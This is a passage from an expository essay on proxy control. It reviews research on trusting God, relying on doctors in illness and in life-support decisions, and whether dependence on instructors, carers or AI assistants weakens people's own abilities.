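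These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that dependence has an effect this large. The flood experiment suggests that dependence can even lower people's ratings. A hospital with no competitors may also be excellent, and then its patients are right to trust it, whatever their reasons. Still, the research on dependence gives us a reason to check trust against other evidence, such as how many patients recover or what people think of the hospital after they have moved away.

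Such checks matter most when people cannot leave. Pettit wants people to be able to contest what their rulers do, but people will use that power only if they notice something wrong. If need makes people trust a ruler more, those who most depend on him will be the slowest to complain, and he may take their silence for consent. The subjects of a generous ruler who accepts no petitions could sincerely praise him for years after he had stopped caring what they wanted.

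## Whether trusting God to take charge goes with better wellbeing

For believers, God is the most capable proxy possible, but one whose work they cannot check. Psychologists can't observe whether God responds to anyone, so they can instead ask believers how much they leave to God and test whether those who leave more are happier or less distressed.

### Waiting for God, working with God and working alone

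Suppose a churchgoer falls behind on her mortgage. She may wait for God to deal with it. She may pray about it, phone the bank, and think of the call as something she and God are doing together. Or she may phone the bank without involving God at all. Pargament, Kennell and colleagues (1988), in *Religion and the Problem-Solving Process*, called these the deferring, collaborative and self-directing styles. They wrote a set of statements for each, some about solving a problem and some about making sense of it afterwards. Fruchter (2018), in *Religious Problem-Solving as Pragmatic Theology*, quotes several, which come to roughly this:

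| Style | Solving the problem | Making sense of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring | I let God decide what to do instead of looking for a solution | I don't think much about past troubles, because God makes sense of them for me |
| Collaborative | God and I decide as partners | I work with God to make sense of what happened |
| Self-directing | I choose a solution without God's input | I make sense of what happened without relying on God |

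People who believe in God can still have a self-directing style. Pargament and colleagues developed the scales with Presbyterians and Lutherans in the American Midwest who went to church regularly. One participant explained that God had supplied the skills and strengths for solving problems alone.

Among 197 church members, those with a more collaborative style tended to be more committed to their religion and to score higher on measures of competence, such as self-esteem. Those with a more deferring style scored lower on these measures. Those with a more self-directing style were less involved in traditional religion but generally functioned well.

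Bandura would have expected deferring people to score lower, since he thought that relying on proxies deprives people of chances to build their own skills. But Pargament and colleagues suggest that deferring gives people answers to questions they are less able to resolve themselves, so low competence may lead people to defer. The comparison is also partly between people who act and people who wait. The collaborative churchgoer and the self-directing one both phone the bank, which may agree to smaller payments. The deferring one doesn't phone, so she could end up worse off even if trusting God does her no harm in itself.

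Self-direction looks less healthy in studies of anxiety. In 1991 Schaefer and Gorsuch found that self-directing people were more anxious than deferring or collaborative people, and more likely to think of God as false or worthless. Fruchter suspects that some of the self-directing people were going through a crisis of faith and had stopped trusting God to help. But DeVantier (1996), in *Religious Problem-Solving Style as a Function of Spiritual Well-Being, Locus of Control*, describes another 1991 study in which the self-directing style was associated with less guilt about sin and the other two styles with more.

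Fruchter also doubts that collaborating is much better than deferring. She points out that the two styles tend to have very similar outcomes except on personal competence, where people who see themselves as doing some of the work are bound to score higher. In her view, it matters more whether believers think God is powerful and involved in their lives than whether they see themselves as God's partners.

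Some later evidence separates the two. *Religious Problem Solving Styles within an American Religious Ideological Surround* (2023) reports a study of 309 American university students, most of them Christian. The collaborative style was associated with good psychological adjustment and the self-directing style was not, while the results for deferring were ambiguous. An earlier study of Muslims in Iran found broadly the same pattern, although the results for deferring were ambiguous in different ways.

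Leaving things to God also seems to differ from feeling that other people run one's life. DeVantier gave 203 students Levenson's three locus-of-control scales and the questionnaire on religious styles. Students who deferred more to God did not score significantly higher or lower on belief in powerful others or in chance. So although high powerful-others scores sometimes go with stress and depression, that is poor evidence that deferring to God is bad for people.

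### Surrendering, waiting and pleading

Pargament later helped to develop a longer questionnaire, the RCOPE, which has 105 items about religious ways of coping. BGSU's *Measuring S/R Coping* (2013), a guide from Bowling Green State University, lists five that people use to gain control. Two are the collaborative and self-directing styles. The other three divide up what it means to leave things to God:

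- In active surrender, a person deliberately gives control to God, as the churchgoer might by doing all she can about the mortgage and then handing the result over.
- In passive deferral, she simply waits for God to control the situation.
- In pleading, she begs God for a miracle or for direct help.

Pleading is the closest of the three to proxy control in Bandura's sense, because it is an attempt to influence what the proxy does. Someone who pleads presumably believes that asking raises the chance of rescue. Someone who waits quietly may believe that God will do what is best whether she asks or not, in which case she is trusting God without trying to influence what God does.

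BGSU warns against ranking these methods for all situations, because a method that helps in one may cause trouble in another. A woman waiting for a biopsy result can't change it, so leaving it to God is unlikely to hurt her and may spare her a week of worry. But if she has found a lump and not yet seen a doctor, leaving it to God could kill her by delaying treatment.

### God-mediated control among older Americans

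Neal Krause, who studies religion and ageing, has asked older Americans about God-mediated control. Hayward and Krause (2012), in *Trajectories of Late-Life Change in God-Mediated Control*, use the term to mean people's belief that they and God can reach their goals together, which is close to the collaborative style. Researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree, for example, that they can succeed with God's help.

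In 2005 Krause reported that older people with a stronger sense of God-mediated control were more satisfied with their lives, more optimistic and less anxious about death, and had higher self-esteem. Part of the link with optimism comes from the wording of the questions, because someone who agrees that they can succeed with God's help is already expressing optimism. Life satisfaction overlaps less with the belief, so it is better evidence that the belief goes with wellbeing.

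The strength of the link also depends on people's denomination. *God-Mediated Control and Optimism* found that older Conservative Protestants were more optimistic than older members of other denominations. Much of the difference arose because God-mediated control was more strongly linked to optimism among the Conservative Protestants.

The evidence on death anxiety also has weaknesses. In another study, Krause related death anxiety to trust in God and to feeling forgiven by God. Center for Mind and Culture's *Accepting Mortality* notes that his model did not control for age or race, even though older respondents were less anxious about death and trust in God varied with race. Krause also wanted better measures of death anxiety.

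*God-Mediated Control and Change in Self-Rated Health* used a survey that followed older people over time. It found that people who went to church more often had a stronger sense of God-mediated control, and that people with a stronger sense of it were more optimistic and found more meaning in life. Optimistic people who found life meaningful then rated their health more favourably as time passed. Only this last link concerns change over time, so the belief in partnership with God could be a by-product of whatever makes churchgoers hopeful.

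Upenieks and Ford-Robertson (2021), in *Give Thanks in All Circumstances*, studied 1,005 older Christians. Among those who had lost someone close or fallen ill, people who felt more grateful to God tended to rate their health better. A stronger belief in God as a partner statistically explained part of this association.

*Social involvement in religious institutions and god-mediated control beliefs* found that older African Americans had a stronger sense of God-mediated control than older White people and were more likely to keep it over time. Education made no significant difference. Krause has also found that older Black people are more likely than older White people to gain the health benefits of religion.

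Hayward and Krause surveyed older adults four times over seven years to see whether people turn to God as their own control declines. Among Black adults, God-mediated control grew in those who had little personal control, as compensatory control theory predicts. Among White adults, it grew in the highly religious and shrank in the less religious. Perhaps people with little control find God a convincing substitute only if their community already treats God as a partner in daily life. The results fit this explanation but don't test it.

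### Believing that God has already decided

The sociologist Scott Schieman studies the sense of divine control, the belief that God determines the course of one's life. *When Resilience Becomes Risk*, a study of African American men, reproduces a four-item scale for it. Respondents say whether they depend on God for help and guidance, whether they decide what to do without relying on God (scored in reverse), whether they see good and bad events as part of God's plan for them, and whether God has decided what their life will be.

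These statements describe two different kinds of proxy. A God who gives help and guidance might respond to a person's requests, while one who has already decided what her life shall be probably wouldn't. Many believers would agree with all four statements, so a high total doesn't show whether they think prayer changes anything.

Live Science's *God Helps with Personal Decisions, Most Americans Say* reports US survey results from Schieman in which 61% of respondents believed that God had determined the direction and course of their lives. Far fewer (32%) agreed that there was no sense in planning a lot because their fate was in God's hands.

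People with more education and higher incomes were less likely to believe in divine intervention. But those who were also heavily involved in religious practice believed in it about as much as poorer and less educated people did. This makes it harder to explain the belief simply as a consolation for people with few other resources.

According to Newswise's *Religious beliefs and devotion linked to sense of personal control*, Schieman found that people who think God is in charge felt less personal control only if they seldom prayed or attended services. This may be because regular prayer makes God seem like someone who listens, but people who feel in control of their lives may also find it easier to get to church every week.

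Researchers disagree about whether believing that God is in charge helps people in trouble. *Kept in His Care* gives reasons to expect that it could help or hurt. A mother whose son dies may bear his death better if she believes that God had a purpose, or she may suffer more because she has to believe that God chose it.

Evidence from the workplace mostly supports the first possibility. American workers surveyed in 2005 and again in 2007 tended to be more depressed if their jobs had become less secure or their money troubles had grown. This link was weaker among workers whose sense of divine control had grown over the same period, and stronger among those in whom it had shrunk. Both differences were larger among less educated workers, who may have had fewer other ways to protect themselves.

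This is better evidence than a single survey, but the changes in belief, strain and depression all happened within the same two years, so depression could have caused the loss of faith rather than resulted from it. For example, a worker who becomes depressed after losing his savings may stop believing that God is looking after him.

Personal control still seems to matter when people trust in God. *Beyond God and Government* found, in international data on 490,579 people, that personal control predicted health, happiness and life satisfaction over and above reliance on God and trust in government. Religious belief still predicted better health. But more personal control may not always bring the same benefit. Schieman (2018) notes in *The Powerful Other* that some studies have found a curved relationship between personal control and depression.

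### When God seems to have failed

A believer who feels that God has stopped listening may think there is nobody else to turn to, unlike a client who can replace an unresponsive lawyer. She may also wonder what she did to deserve God's silence. Researchers call such experiences religious struggle. The short form of the RCOPE includes items about wondering whether God had abandoned them, feeling punished by God for a lack of devotion, and questioning God's love or power.

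Struggle helps to explain why early studies of religious coping gave mixed results. *Religious coping and psychological adjustment to stress* (Ano and Vasconcelles, 2005) combined 49 of them and found that positive forms of religious coping went with better adjustment and negative forms with worse. *Religiousness and depression* (Smith, McCullough and Poll, 2003) had found that more religious people generally had fewer symptoms of depression, especially in studies of people under stress. But people who blamed God for their difficulties, or used religious activities to avoid them, had more symptoms.

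Avoiding a problem through religious activity is close to passive deferral. Someone who goes to a prayer meeting every night to avoid opening the bank's letters is leaving the matter to God, much like someone who simply waits. Smith and colleagues' finding therefore counts somewhat against deferral, although they grouped avoidance with blaming God, which is a very different state of mind.

Studies that follow people over time better show what comes first. Bockrath, Pargament and colleagues combined longitudinal studies in *Religious and Spiritual Struggles and Their Links to Psychological Adjustment* (2021) and found that people who struggled more with religion tended to have more psychological problems later. BGSU also cites a two-year study in which religious struggle predicted death among elderly medical patients. People who are closer to death may have more reason to feel abandoned, so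 the reliability of that result depends on how well the researchers accounted for how ill each patient was. BGSU adds that struggle may sometimes lead to growth in the long run, even if it is distressing at the time.

Believers can miss out on the benefits of trust if they feel distant from God, even if they don't feel abandoned. Kent and Bradshaw, two sociologists at Baylor University, studied prayer, optimism, self-esteem and contentment in older people. According to Baptist Standard's *Older people who feel close to God*, frequent prayer went with greater wellbeing among those who felt close to God, but those who felt distant did not get the same benefit.

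In a longitudinal survey of 1,024 older Christians (also described by Newswise), wellbeing seemed to decline among people who sought God's forgiveness without feeling securely attached to God. They were asking a proxy for forgiveness without much confidence that it would answer. If that lack of confidence explains the decline, asking may help only people who already expect an answer.

### What else could explain the links

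Distress can make people turn to God, so a survey taken during a crisis may find that people who rely on God most are doing worst, even if their faith is helping them. During the first wave of COVID-19, positive religious coping had almost no overall relation to psychological symptoms (r = −0.02), but it went with more symptoms among women and younger people, who found the pandemic more distressing. BGSU calls this a mobilisation effect and thinks it may cancel out some of the benefits of religious coping in studies that question people only once.

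Reverse causation can also make religion look more beneficial than it is. A woman with a good marriage and good health can more easily believe that God is her partner than one who has prayed for years without relief. Longitudinal studies reduce this problem, and across 48 of them, religion and spirituality predicted slightly better mental health later on (r = 0.08). If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the more religious of two random people would later have better mental health about 53% of the time. These results cover many aspects of religion, including churchgoing and support from church members, so the effect of trusting God could be larger or smaller.

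Support from a congregation is the most obvious rival explanation. *Social involvement in religious institutions and god-mediated control beliefs* found that attending services and receiving spiritual support from fellow members helped older people keep their sense of God-mediated control. *Religion and Mental Health in Racial and Ethnic Minority Populations* reviews studies of older Black adults in which those who received emotional support from other members tended to be more satisfied with life, and those who received it from clergy tended to have greater self-worth. The churchgoer with the mortgage may feel better because a friend from church sat with her while she phoned the bank. If she credits God with the friend's help, that help will be recorded as trust in God when she answers a survey.

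Researchers can adjust for how often people attend services and how much support they report, but the quality of their friendships is harder to adjust for. People who lose their faith often lose their congregation at the same time.

The surveys also seldom separate the belief that God controls events from the belief that God listens. Kent and Bradshaw's results suggest that the second may matter more, since how close people felt to God affected what they gained from prayer. But feeling close to God could be comforting in itself, even without any belief that God will change what happens. To separate these beliefs and feelings, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they believe God decides events, whether they believe prayer can alter those decisions, and how close they feel to God, preferably before anything goes wrong.

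### Whether partnership does better than deferral

Treating God as a partner has been linked to better wellbeing more consistently than deferring to God. Among Pargament's church members, partnership went with greater competence and deferral with less. Among the students in the United States and Iran, partnership went with better adjustment, while the results for deferral were unclear. The advantage of partnership seems to be smaller for anxiety, where both groups were less anxious than people who left God out. None of these studies assigned people to a style, so they can't show that the styles caused the differences.

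Much of the advantage of treating God as a partner may come from also acting on the problem oneself. If so, the advantage should be largest for problems people can do something about, such as debt, and should shrink or disappear for those they can't, such as bereavement. The effects of active surrender would then be hard to distinguish from those of partnership, because someone who actively surrenders also does her best before handing the rest to God.

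A believer who works hard, sleeps well and has kind friends at church could gain all these benefits whether God helped her, existed but did nothing, or didn't exist. Her wellbeing is a good reason to respect her trust, but we can't tell from it whether God acts as her proxy.

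## Whether handing decisions to doctors and other experts eases distress

Doctors are easier to study as proxies than God is, because it is possible to judge roughly how much a doctor can help. Researchers can therefore study whether patients who rely on a doctor feel better, and whether this depends on how much the doctor can help.

### Giving up control to limit the worst outcome

The psychologist Suzanne Miller's explanation of why people want control also predicts when they should give it up. In *Controllability and Human Stress* (1979), she argued that control reduces stress because it limits how bad things can get. Someone who can stop an unpleasant event expects her relief to last, while someone who can't has to worry that something worse is coming. Miller called this the minimax hypothesis because people with control believe they have minimised the maximum danger.

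This would explain why the button in Glass and Singer's noise experiment helped people who never pressed it, since they knew they could stop the noise if it became unbearable. But the noise also seemed less unpleasant to them, which the hypothesis doesn't explain on its own. Miller found that the hypothesis fitted all the evidence only if she assumed that unpleasant events hurt less when people are relaxed.

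If people want control so that they can limit the worst that can happen, they should hand it over whenever somebody else can limit it better. Suppose a walker is on a mountain in fog. If she finds her own way down, she has a 90% chance of taking two hours and a 10% chance of getting lost and taking twelve. A guide offers to take her down a longer path that always takes four hours. On her own she would take three hours on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3), so she would turn him down if she cared only about the average. If she wants to limit the worst that can happen, she will go with the guide, because the longest she could take is four hours with him and twelve on her own.

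In the experiments Bandura cited, people who believed they were less skilled let someone else deal with a threat, which fits this prediction. Bandura saw this as evidence that self-doubt makes people dependent, but if their doubts were accurate, letting someone else act was also sensible.

The guide has to be reliable as well as skilled. If he might leave the walker halfway down, the worst outcome with him may be as bad as getting lost alone. She also has to judge his skill and reliability before she follows him, and she may judge them badly. So the minimax hypothesis gives people a reason to rely on proxies they believe to be competent and trustworthy, but doing so may not make them any safer.

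### Patients who believe that others can control their illness

Taylor, Lichtman and Wood (1984), in *Attributions, Beliefs About Control, and Adjustment to Breast Cancer*, interviewed 78 women from a private practice in Los Angeles, typically about two years after surgery. They asked each woman how much control she had over the course of her cancer, such as whether it came back, and how much someone or something else had. Just over half (56%) thought they had at least some control, and 68% thought someone or something else did, in most cases their doctors or treatment.

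The researchers combined ratings by the woman, her doctor and the interviewer into a single score for psychological adjustment. They then divided the women by how strongly they held each belief. The average scores, where higher means better adjusted, were:

| | Stronger belief in others' control | Weaker belief in others' control |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief in own control | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Weaker belief in own control | −0.13 | −0.62 |

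Women's faith in their own control and their faith in others were each independently associated with better adjustment. Among women with little faith in their own control, those with more faith in others scored about half a standard deviation higher on adjustment (−0.13 against −0.62). These links remained after accounting for prognosis and education, so they don't merely reflect women with milder cancers having more reason to be confident.

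Earlier experiments had suggested that people feel more in control when they act for themselves than when someone acts for them. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the participants in those experiments could have done the job just as well as the person who did it for them. A cancer patient can't operate on herself, so she has more to gain from believing in her surgeon.

Many of the women also felt they could rely on doctors and still have control. Among those who felt they had control over their cancer, 46% said it came from following their treatment. A woman can take every tablet on time, but this will help only if her doctors have chosen the right tablets. The researchers counted belief in this kind of control as belief in one's own control, and it was as strongly associated with good adjustment as belief in control through one's own direct efforts. This is close to what Bandura meant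 by proxy agency.

In 1987 Affleck and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Believing that others could control the disease was associated with better mood among patients with milder symptoms, but with worse mood among those with more severe symptoms. Severely ill patients who believed they themselves could control the course of the disease were also less well adjusted.

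Reed, Taylor and Kemeny (1993), in *Perceived Control and Psychological Adjustment in Gay Men With AIDS*, tested these ideas with 24 men in Los Angeles. They used "vicarious control" for belief in others' control, meaning reliance on powerful people to get a result rather than identification with them. Men who believed they could control their daily symptoms or the course of their illness were better adjusted. Men who believed that other people controlled the course of the illness, or their medical care, were worse adjusted. Both links appeared to be strongest among men in poorer health. Neither a general tendency towards negative feelings nor time since diagnosis explained these links.

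### Why the results differ

The women's doctors could probably do more for them than the men's doctors could. At the time, about 87% of American women with localised breast cancer survived for at least five years, and Taylor and colleagues left out patients whose cancer was too advanced for an interview. Reed and colleagues studied men with an illness that doctors couldn't cure. The men came from a larger group in Los Angeles in which 202 men had developed AIDS, and 129 of those had already died. The available drugs often had severe side effects, and in many cases nobody had established the best dose or when to start.

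A patient who believes her doctors can control her disease will probably find this reassuring while she stays well. If she gets worse, she has to conclude either that she overestimated them or that they aren't doing all they could. Thinking that they are neglecting her may upset her more, just as believers suffer when they feel God has abandoned them. In the breast cancer study, women who blamed another person for their illness tended to be worse adjusted (r = −0.29). Some were angry with a doctor they thought had failed to give the right treatment at the right time.

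But if patients suffer when their disease proves their beliefs about control wrong, the sickest men with AIDS should also have suffered from believing that they could control its course themselves. Reed and colleagues predicted this from Affleck's results, but didn't find it. Perhaps a man who sleeps well and avoids infections can always find some sign that his own efforts are working, but can only guess what his doctors' efforts are achieving.

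The men may also have taken some of the questions differently. A man who says that other people control his medical care could mean that he has excellent doctors, or that nobody asks him what he wants. Levenson's powerful-others scale has the same ambiguity. The ambiguity can't fully explain the results, though, because the men who believed others controlled the course of the disease were also worse adjusted, and Taylor and colleagues had asked the women a very similar question.

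The AIDS study also had only 24 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and any comparison between healthier and sicker men would have only about a dozen in each group. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than those of the breast cancer study, although they agree with what Affleck found among severely ill arthritis patients.

These studies also can't show whether the distress or the reliance on doctors came first. A man who is already depressed may stop believing that he can do anything about his illness and conclude that it is all up to the doctors. For personal control, there is some evidence against this kind of explanation. Taylor and other colleagues followed people at high risk of sudden cardiac death and found that those who felt more in control were better adjusted later. The data didn't fit the opposite explanation,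 that good adjustment led to feelings of control. But faith in doctors may not work the same way.

### Decisions too painful to make

People sometimes want to hand over a decision they are capable of making. When the American surgeon Atul Gawande had to decide how doctors should treat his premature daughter, he wanted doctors he had never met to decide for him. He wrote that he couldn't have lived with the guilt if he had chosen and something had gone wrong. As a surgeon he was better placed to choose than most parents, so his reluctance came from wanting protection from blame, including self-blame, and not from a lack of competence.

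*Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) used 19 interviews to compare American and French parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made this decision in the nine American cases, while in the ten French cases the doctors had made it and taken the parents' consent for granted. The researchers contacted the parents two or three months after the death.

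The American parents generally expressed more distress than the French parents, and several of them blamed themselves. One mother felt she had "played a part in an execution". Another kept thinking that her son would still be alive if the doctors had not removed his ventilator. None of the French parents mentioned guilt. A French mother who worked as a nurse in intensive care said she had no regrets about the decision because she had not been the one to end her son's life.

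Neither group was entirely happy with its role. Most of the American parents were glad to have taken part in decisions about treatment but wished they had not had to make this one. Several French parents were relieved that the doctors had decided, while others resented not being asked. One mother said she preferred doctors to make the decision, but also that they shouldn't make it alone.

The two groups differed in other ways that could explain why the French parents coped better. American families dealt with frequently changing medical teams and got less emotional support. French doctors said less about alternative treatments, and French parents seemed more confident that their doctors knew best. American doctors often offered to withdraw care only when a baby was very likely to die anyway, so parents had less real choice than it might appear, though they still felt they were choosing between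 life and death.

### What happened when researchers varied who decided

Botti and colleagues ran three experiments with students at Cornell University to isolate the effect of choosing. Each student imagined being the parent of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. Julie would die if the doctors turned off the ventilator. If they kept it on, she had about a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with damage so severe that she could never walk, speak or interact with others.

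In the first experiment, 177 students were assigned at random to three groups. One group made the choice, and 71% of its members decided to withdraw treatment. Another group read that the doctors had explained both options and then decided to withdraw treatment themselves. The last group read that the doctors had made this decision, but not that continuing had been an option. The main comparison left out students who had chosen to continue, so that Julie died in every case. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 9, were:

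| | Parent decided | Doctors decided and explained both options | Doctors decided without mentioning the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions | 7.35 | 6.61 | 7.53 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.77 | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| Liking for their role in the decision | 1.60 | 6.54 | 5.77 |
| Wish to swap roles | 2.74 | 4.76 | 4.48 |

Students who decided for themselves were more confident that the decision was right than students whose doctors explained both options and decided for them, but they felt worse. They disliked having to decide, yet had little wish to let the doctors do it. Students whose doctors decided without mentioning the alternative felt as bad as those who decided for themselves, so handing over the decision seemed to help only when the doctors also explained the options.

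In the second experiment, the doctors explained both options but decided to continue treatment, which most students who had the choice did not want. Students whose doctors decided still felt less bad than those who chose (6.25 against 6.97), whether or not they agreed with the doctors. Those who disagreed rated their confidence that the decision was right at only 3.70 out of 9 on average, so their relief can't have come from thinking that an expert had chosen better. Only 20 students disagreed, so the result is tentative.

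The students seem to have felt this relief because they weren't responsible, although they had lost control over what happened. The relief didn't come from control over the doctors, who would have continued treatment whatever the parents asked for or wanted, and so would score 0 for responsiveness to both requests and wants.

The third experiment tested whether parents could be spared some of this responsibility while keeping the choice. For half the students, the doctors added that in their opinion there was nothing else to be done but withdraw treatment. The average ratings of negative emotion were:

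| | Parent decided | Doctors decided |
|---|---|---|
| Without the doctors' opinion | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| With the doctors' opinion | 6.81 | 6.89 |

When the doctors gave their opinion, students who decided as the baby's parents felt no worse than those who had no choice. Botti and colleagues think the opinion made the choice feel less like the cause of the baby's death. But nearly half of the gap between the two groups closed because the students without a choice felt worse. Feeling less responsible can't easily explain that, because these students had little responsibility to begin with. Perhaps hearing that the case was hopeless made the death seem sadder.

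The experiments support the idea that choosing itself adds to distress, since students in both roles read about the same hospital and the same baby. They can't show how long the difference would last, because the students spent only 15 minutes imagining the situation. Years later, a bereaved parent may come to feel that making the decision was the last thing she could do for her child, or she may still regret it, and we can't tell from these experiments which is more common.

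### What people will give up to keep a decision

When a decision isn't so painful, people often prefer to make it themselves, even if that means giving something up. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this preference in money in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants could make a decision about a project or delegate it to someone else. They first stated the least effort the other person would have to put in before they would delegate. That effort determined the project's chance of success. The minimum they chose showed the point at which they considered keeping the decision and delegating it equally good.

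The researchers then turned both options into lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities but no decision to make, and measured how much each lottery was worth to the participant. Suppose a woman will delegate only if the delegated project is worth at least $12 to her as a lottery, while the project she controls is worth $10. She is in effect paying $2 to keep the decision. Most participants required the delegated lottery to be worth more than the other. If they had cared only about their winnings, the two would have been worth the same.

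This seems to conflict with the relief in Botti's experiments because the two teams measured different things. Bartling and colleagues measured what people would give up to keep a decision, while Botti and colleagues mostly measured how people felt afterwards. The students' wish to swap roles is closer to what Bartling and colleagues measured, and it is consistent with their findings. In all three experiments, students whose doctors decided were more willing to take over the decision than students who had to decide were to give it up. In the third, the first group rated their wish to take over at 6.78 out of 9 on average, while the second group rated their wish to leave the decision to the doctors at 3.75.

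Someone can therefore want to make a decision herself even if making it will leave her feeling worse. Botti and colleagues suggest that many parents think a good parent has to take responsibility for a child, however painful it is. A mother who thinks this may prefer guilt to the feeling that she left her child's fate to strangers. A decision about how to invest $10 involves no such duty and little risk of guilt. The amount people would pay to keep that decision is therefore weak evidence of what they would pay to keep, or be rid of, a decision about life support.

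### When handing over is likely to help

A competent proxy can relieve distress by reducing the danger, as the guide does for the walker. If the proxy can't do much about the danger, relief must come from something else, such as no longer feeling responsible. A doctor who could not save a baby could still spare the parents from making the final decision. So competence probably matters less when the decision is agonising and every option is bad.

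Trust seems to matter in both cases. The French parents often justified their doctors' decisions as a way to end their babies' suffering, whereas the American parents rarely found such comfort. Parents in both countries wanted to be well informed, even when they trusted their doctors. The Americans wanted information in order to decide, and the French wanted to make sure that their doctors were deciding properly. One French mother said that not knowing was the worst part, because it led her either to false hopes or to imagining thousands of possibilities. This fits the first experiment, where parents got no relief from a decision if nobody told them the alternative.

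It is less clear whether people feel better if they choose to hand over a decision than if someone takes it from them. In 1995 Kahn and Baron found that people were willing to leave hypothetical high-stakes treatment decisions to doctors. Botti and colleagues suggest that this differs from their own experiments because giving a decision away is itself a decision. A parent who asks the doctor to decide keeps some control, since she could have decided herself and perhaps can still take the decision back. But she may also keep some of the guilt, because she can blame herself for asking the doctor if she later thinks he was wrong. A parent who was never offered the choice avoids this guilt but may resent the doctor for not asking. Researchers could test this by adding one group of students who can either decide or hand the decision over, and another whose doctors hand the decision back to them.

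People can also hand over part of a decision. Reed and colleagues cite studies in which patients said they preferred their doctors to make medical decisions, but note that researchers haven't always separated decisions about goals from decisions about how to reach them. A man with heart disease may be happy to let his doctor pick the drug, as long as he himself decides whether a longer life is worth constant tiredness. If the doctor decides that too, the man may live longer but not think the extra years were worth it.

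Botti and colleagues therefore advise doctors to find out how ready each patient or parent is to take part in a decision. Judging readiness gives the doctor another kind of influence, because people facing such decisions are easily swayed. A doctor who believes that a mother can't bear to choose may describe one option as the only sensible one, and the mother may agree without realising that the doctor has made the decision for her.

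## Whether reliance weakens people's own ability to act

Bandura thought reliance on proxies could become a cycle, because people who doubt their abilities lean on proxies and then get less practice. This matters more when people turn to trainers, spouses, carers or software for the same help every week than when a mother leaves a decision about life support to the doctors, since she will probably never face another one. To test Bandura's claim, researchers need to see how people manage once the proxy has gone, because a good proxy can hide a lack of skill.

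### Confidence in an instructor

The exercise psychologists Steven Bray, Christopher Shields and Lawrence Brawley have studied reliance on instructors in fitness classes and in rehabilitation programmes for heart patients. They use the term proxy efficacy for people's confidence in the abilities of someone who acts for them. In *An Exploratory Investigation of the Relationship between Proxy Efficacy, Self-efficacy and Exercise*, 127 women in a ten-week fitness class rated their confidence in their instructor.

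Among people in exercise classes, those who preferred regular contact with the instructor were less confident that they could do the exercises and keep up a routine, and had weaker intentions to exercise. They were also less sure they could cope if their class suddenly closed. In a second study, people with this preference found it harder to exercise alone. People who relied more on the instructor tended to have more confidence in the instructor and less in themselves, though someone can have great confidence in an instructor without wanting the instructor there every time.

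Bandura would have predicted all of this, but these people chose how much contact they wanted with the instructor. Someone who has always found exercise difficult has a good reason to join a class and stay close to the instructor. She might have struggled just as much to exercise alone if she had never joined.

An experiment suggests that a good instructor can make people more confident in themselves. In 2013 Bray, Saville and Brawley asked heart patients to imagine working with a member of staff who was either supportive or neutral. Patients who imagined the supportive one were more confident in both that person and themselves, including in their ability to exercise on their own. Imagining a conversation is very different from months of training, and the patients reported their confidence, not how much they later exercised. Still, the result counts against the idea that trusting a proxy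 always makes people trust themselves less.

### Planning less effort

The psychologists Gráinne Fitzsimons and Eli Finkel tested whether people try less hard after thinking about someone who helps them. In the first experiment in *Outsourcing Self-Regulation* (2011), participants thought about how their partner helped them with either their health or their career. Those who thought about health planned to spend less time and effort on it in the coming week than those who thought about their career.

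This could be sensible. A man whose wife cooks healthy meals doesn't need to think as hard about his diet. The second experiment is more worrying. Participants who thought about how their partner helped them succeed academically put off an academic task for longer than people in two control groups, which left them less time for it. Their partners were presumably not going to do the task for them, so they seem to have reduced their own effort without getting anything in return.

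Neither experiment shows that people lost any ability. A student who puts off one task hasn't forgotten how to study, although she might learn less if she put one off every week.

Fitzsimons, Kristin Laurin and Aaron Kay then ran six experiments on the effects of thinking about God, with 353 students. According to Medical Xpress' *Belief in god cuts two ways, study finds* (2011), students who had been thinking about God were less motivated to pursue their own goals but better at resisting temptation.

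Laurin and her colleagues predicted both effects, because people usually think God controls and knows everything. A student has less reason to work at her career if she believes someone else controls it, but more reason to behave if she believes someone is watching. On this account, relying on a proxy might reduce people's effort without weakening their self-control in general.

However, Laurin told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the effects appeared regardless of people's beliefs, even among atheists. Atheists don't expect God to advance their careers, so it's hard to see why they would leave the work to God. Laurin thinks the idea of God is so familiar that it affects even people who don't believe in God. The experiments were also small, averaging about 59 students each (353 ÷ 6), and relied on priming, whose effects have often failed to replicate.

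### Care staff who reward dependence

People may also stop doing things they can still do because being dependent gets them something they want. The psychologist Margret Baltes studied this in nursing homes. Baltes, Burgess and Stewart observed six staff members and their 48 patients for an hour each morning over 11 days (*Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, 1980). Barton, Baltes and Orzech observed 17 staff members and 36 residents (*Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, 1980). In both studies, observers noted what residents did for themselves and how the staff responded.

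Staff tended to reward dependent behaviour with help and attention, and to ignore residents who did things for themselves. For example, a woman who waited for someone to button her cardigan would get help and perhaps a chat, while a neighbour who buttoned her own would get neither.

Suppose a carer stops to talk to a resident on 80% of the mornings when she waits for help, but on only 20% of the mornings when she dresses herself (these numbers are invented). If waiting counts as a request for company, the carer's responsiveness to it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as the lawyer's in the earlier example. Baltes argued that dependence can be a way of getting contact and help. The dogs in Seligman and Maier's experiments had supposedly learned that nothing they did mattered, whereas the resident has learned that her actions strongly affect how much company she gets, and that she gets more by doing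 less for herself.

Her situation resembles that of the ten-year-old boy in Yamaguchi's example of amae, who wants his mother to dress him. But the boy will almost certainly dress himself in a few years, while an 85-year-old who stops using her stiff fingers may be unable to manage the buttons after a year.

These observations can't show that the staff made residents dependent, because staff may have helped the residents who really needed it and left the others alone for lack of time. But Barton and colleagues cite earlier findings that residents' dependence could change with how other people responded to it, so at least some residents could probably do more than they did. If so, carers could help by talking to residents who dress themselves, so that residents no longer have to choose between company and independence.

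### Learning with an AI assistant

AI assistants make it easier to test whether reliance affects skill, because researchers can give an assistant to randomly chosen people and then take it away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people reliably do better while they have the assistant. Measurements taken after it is removed are therefore more useful.

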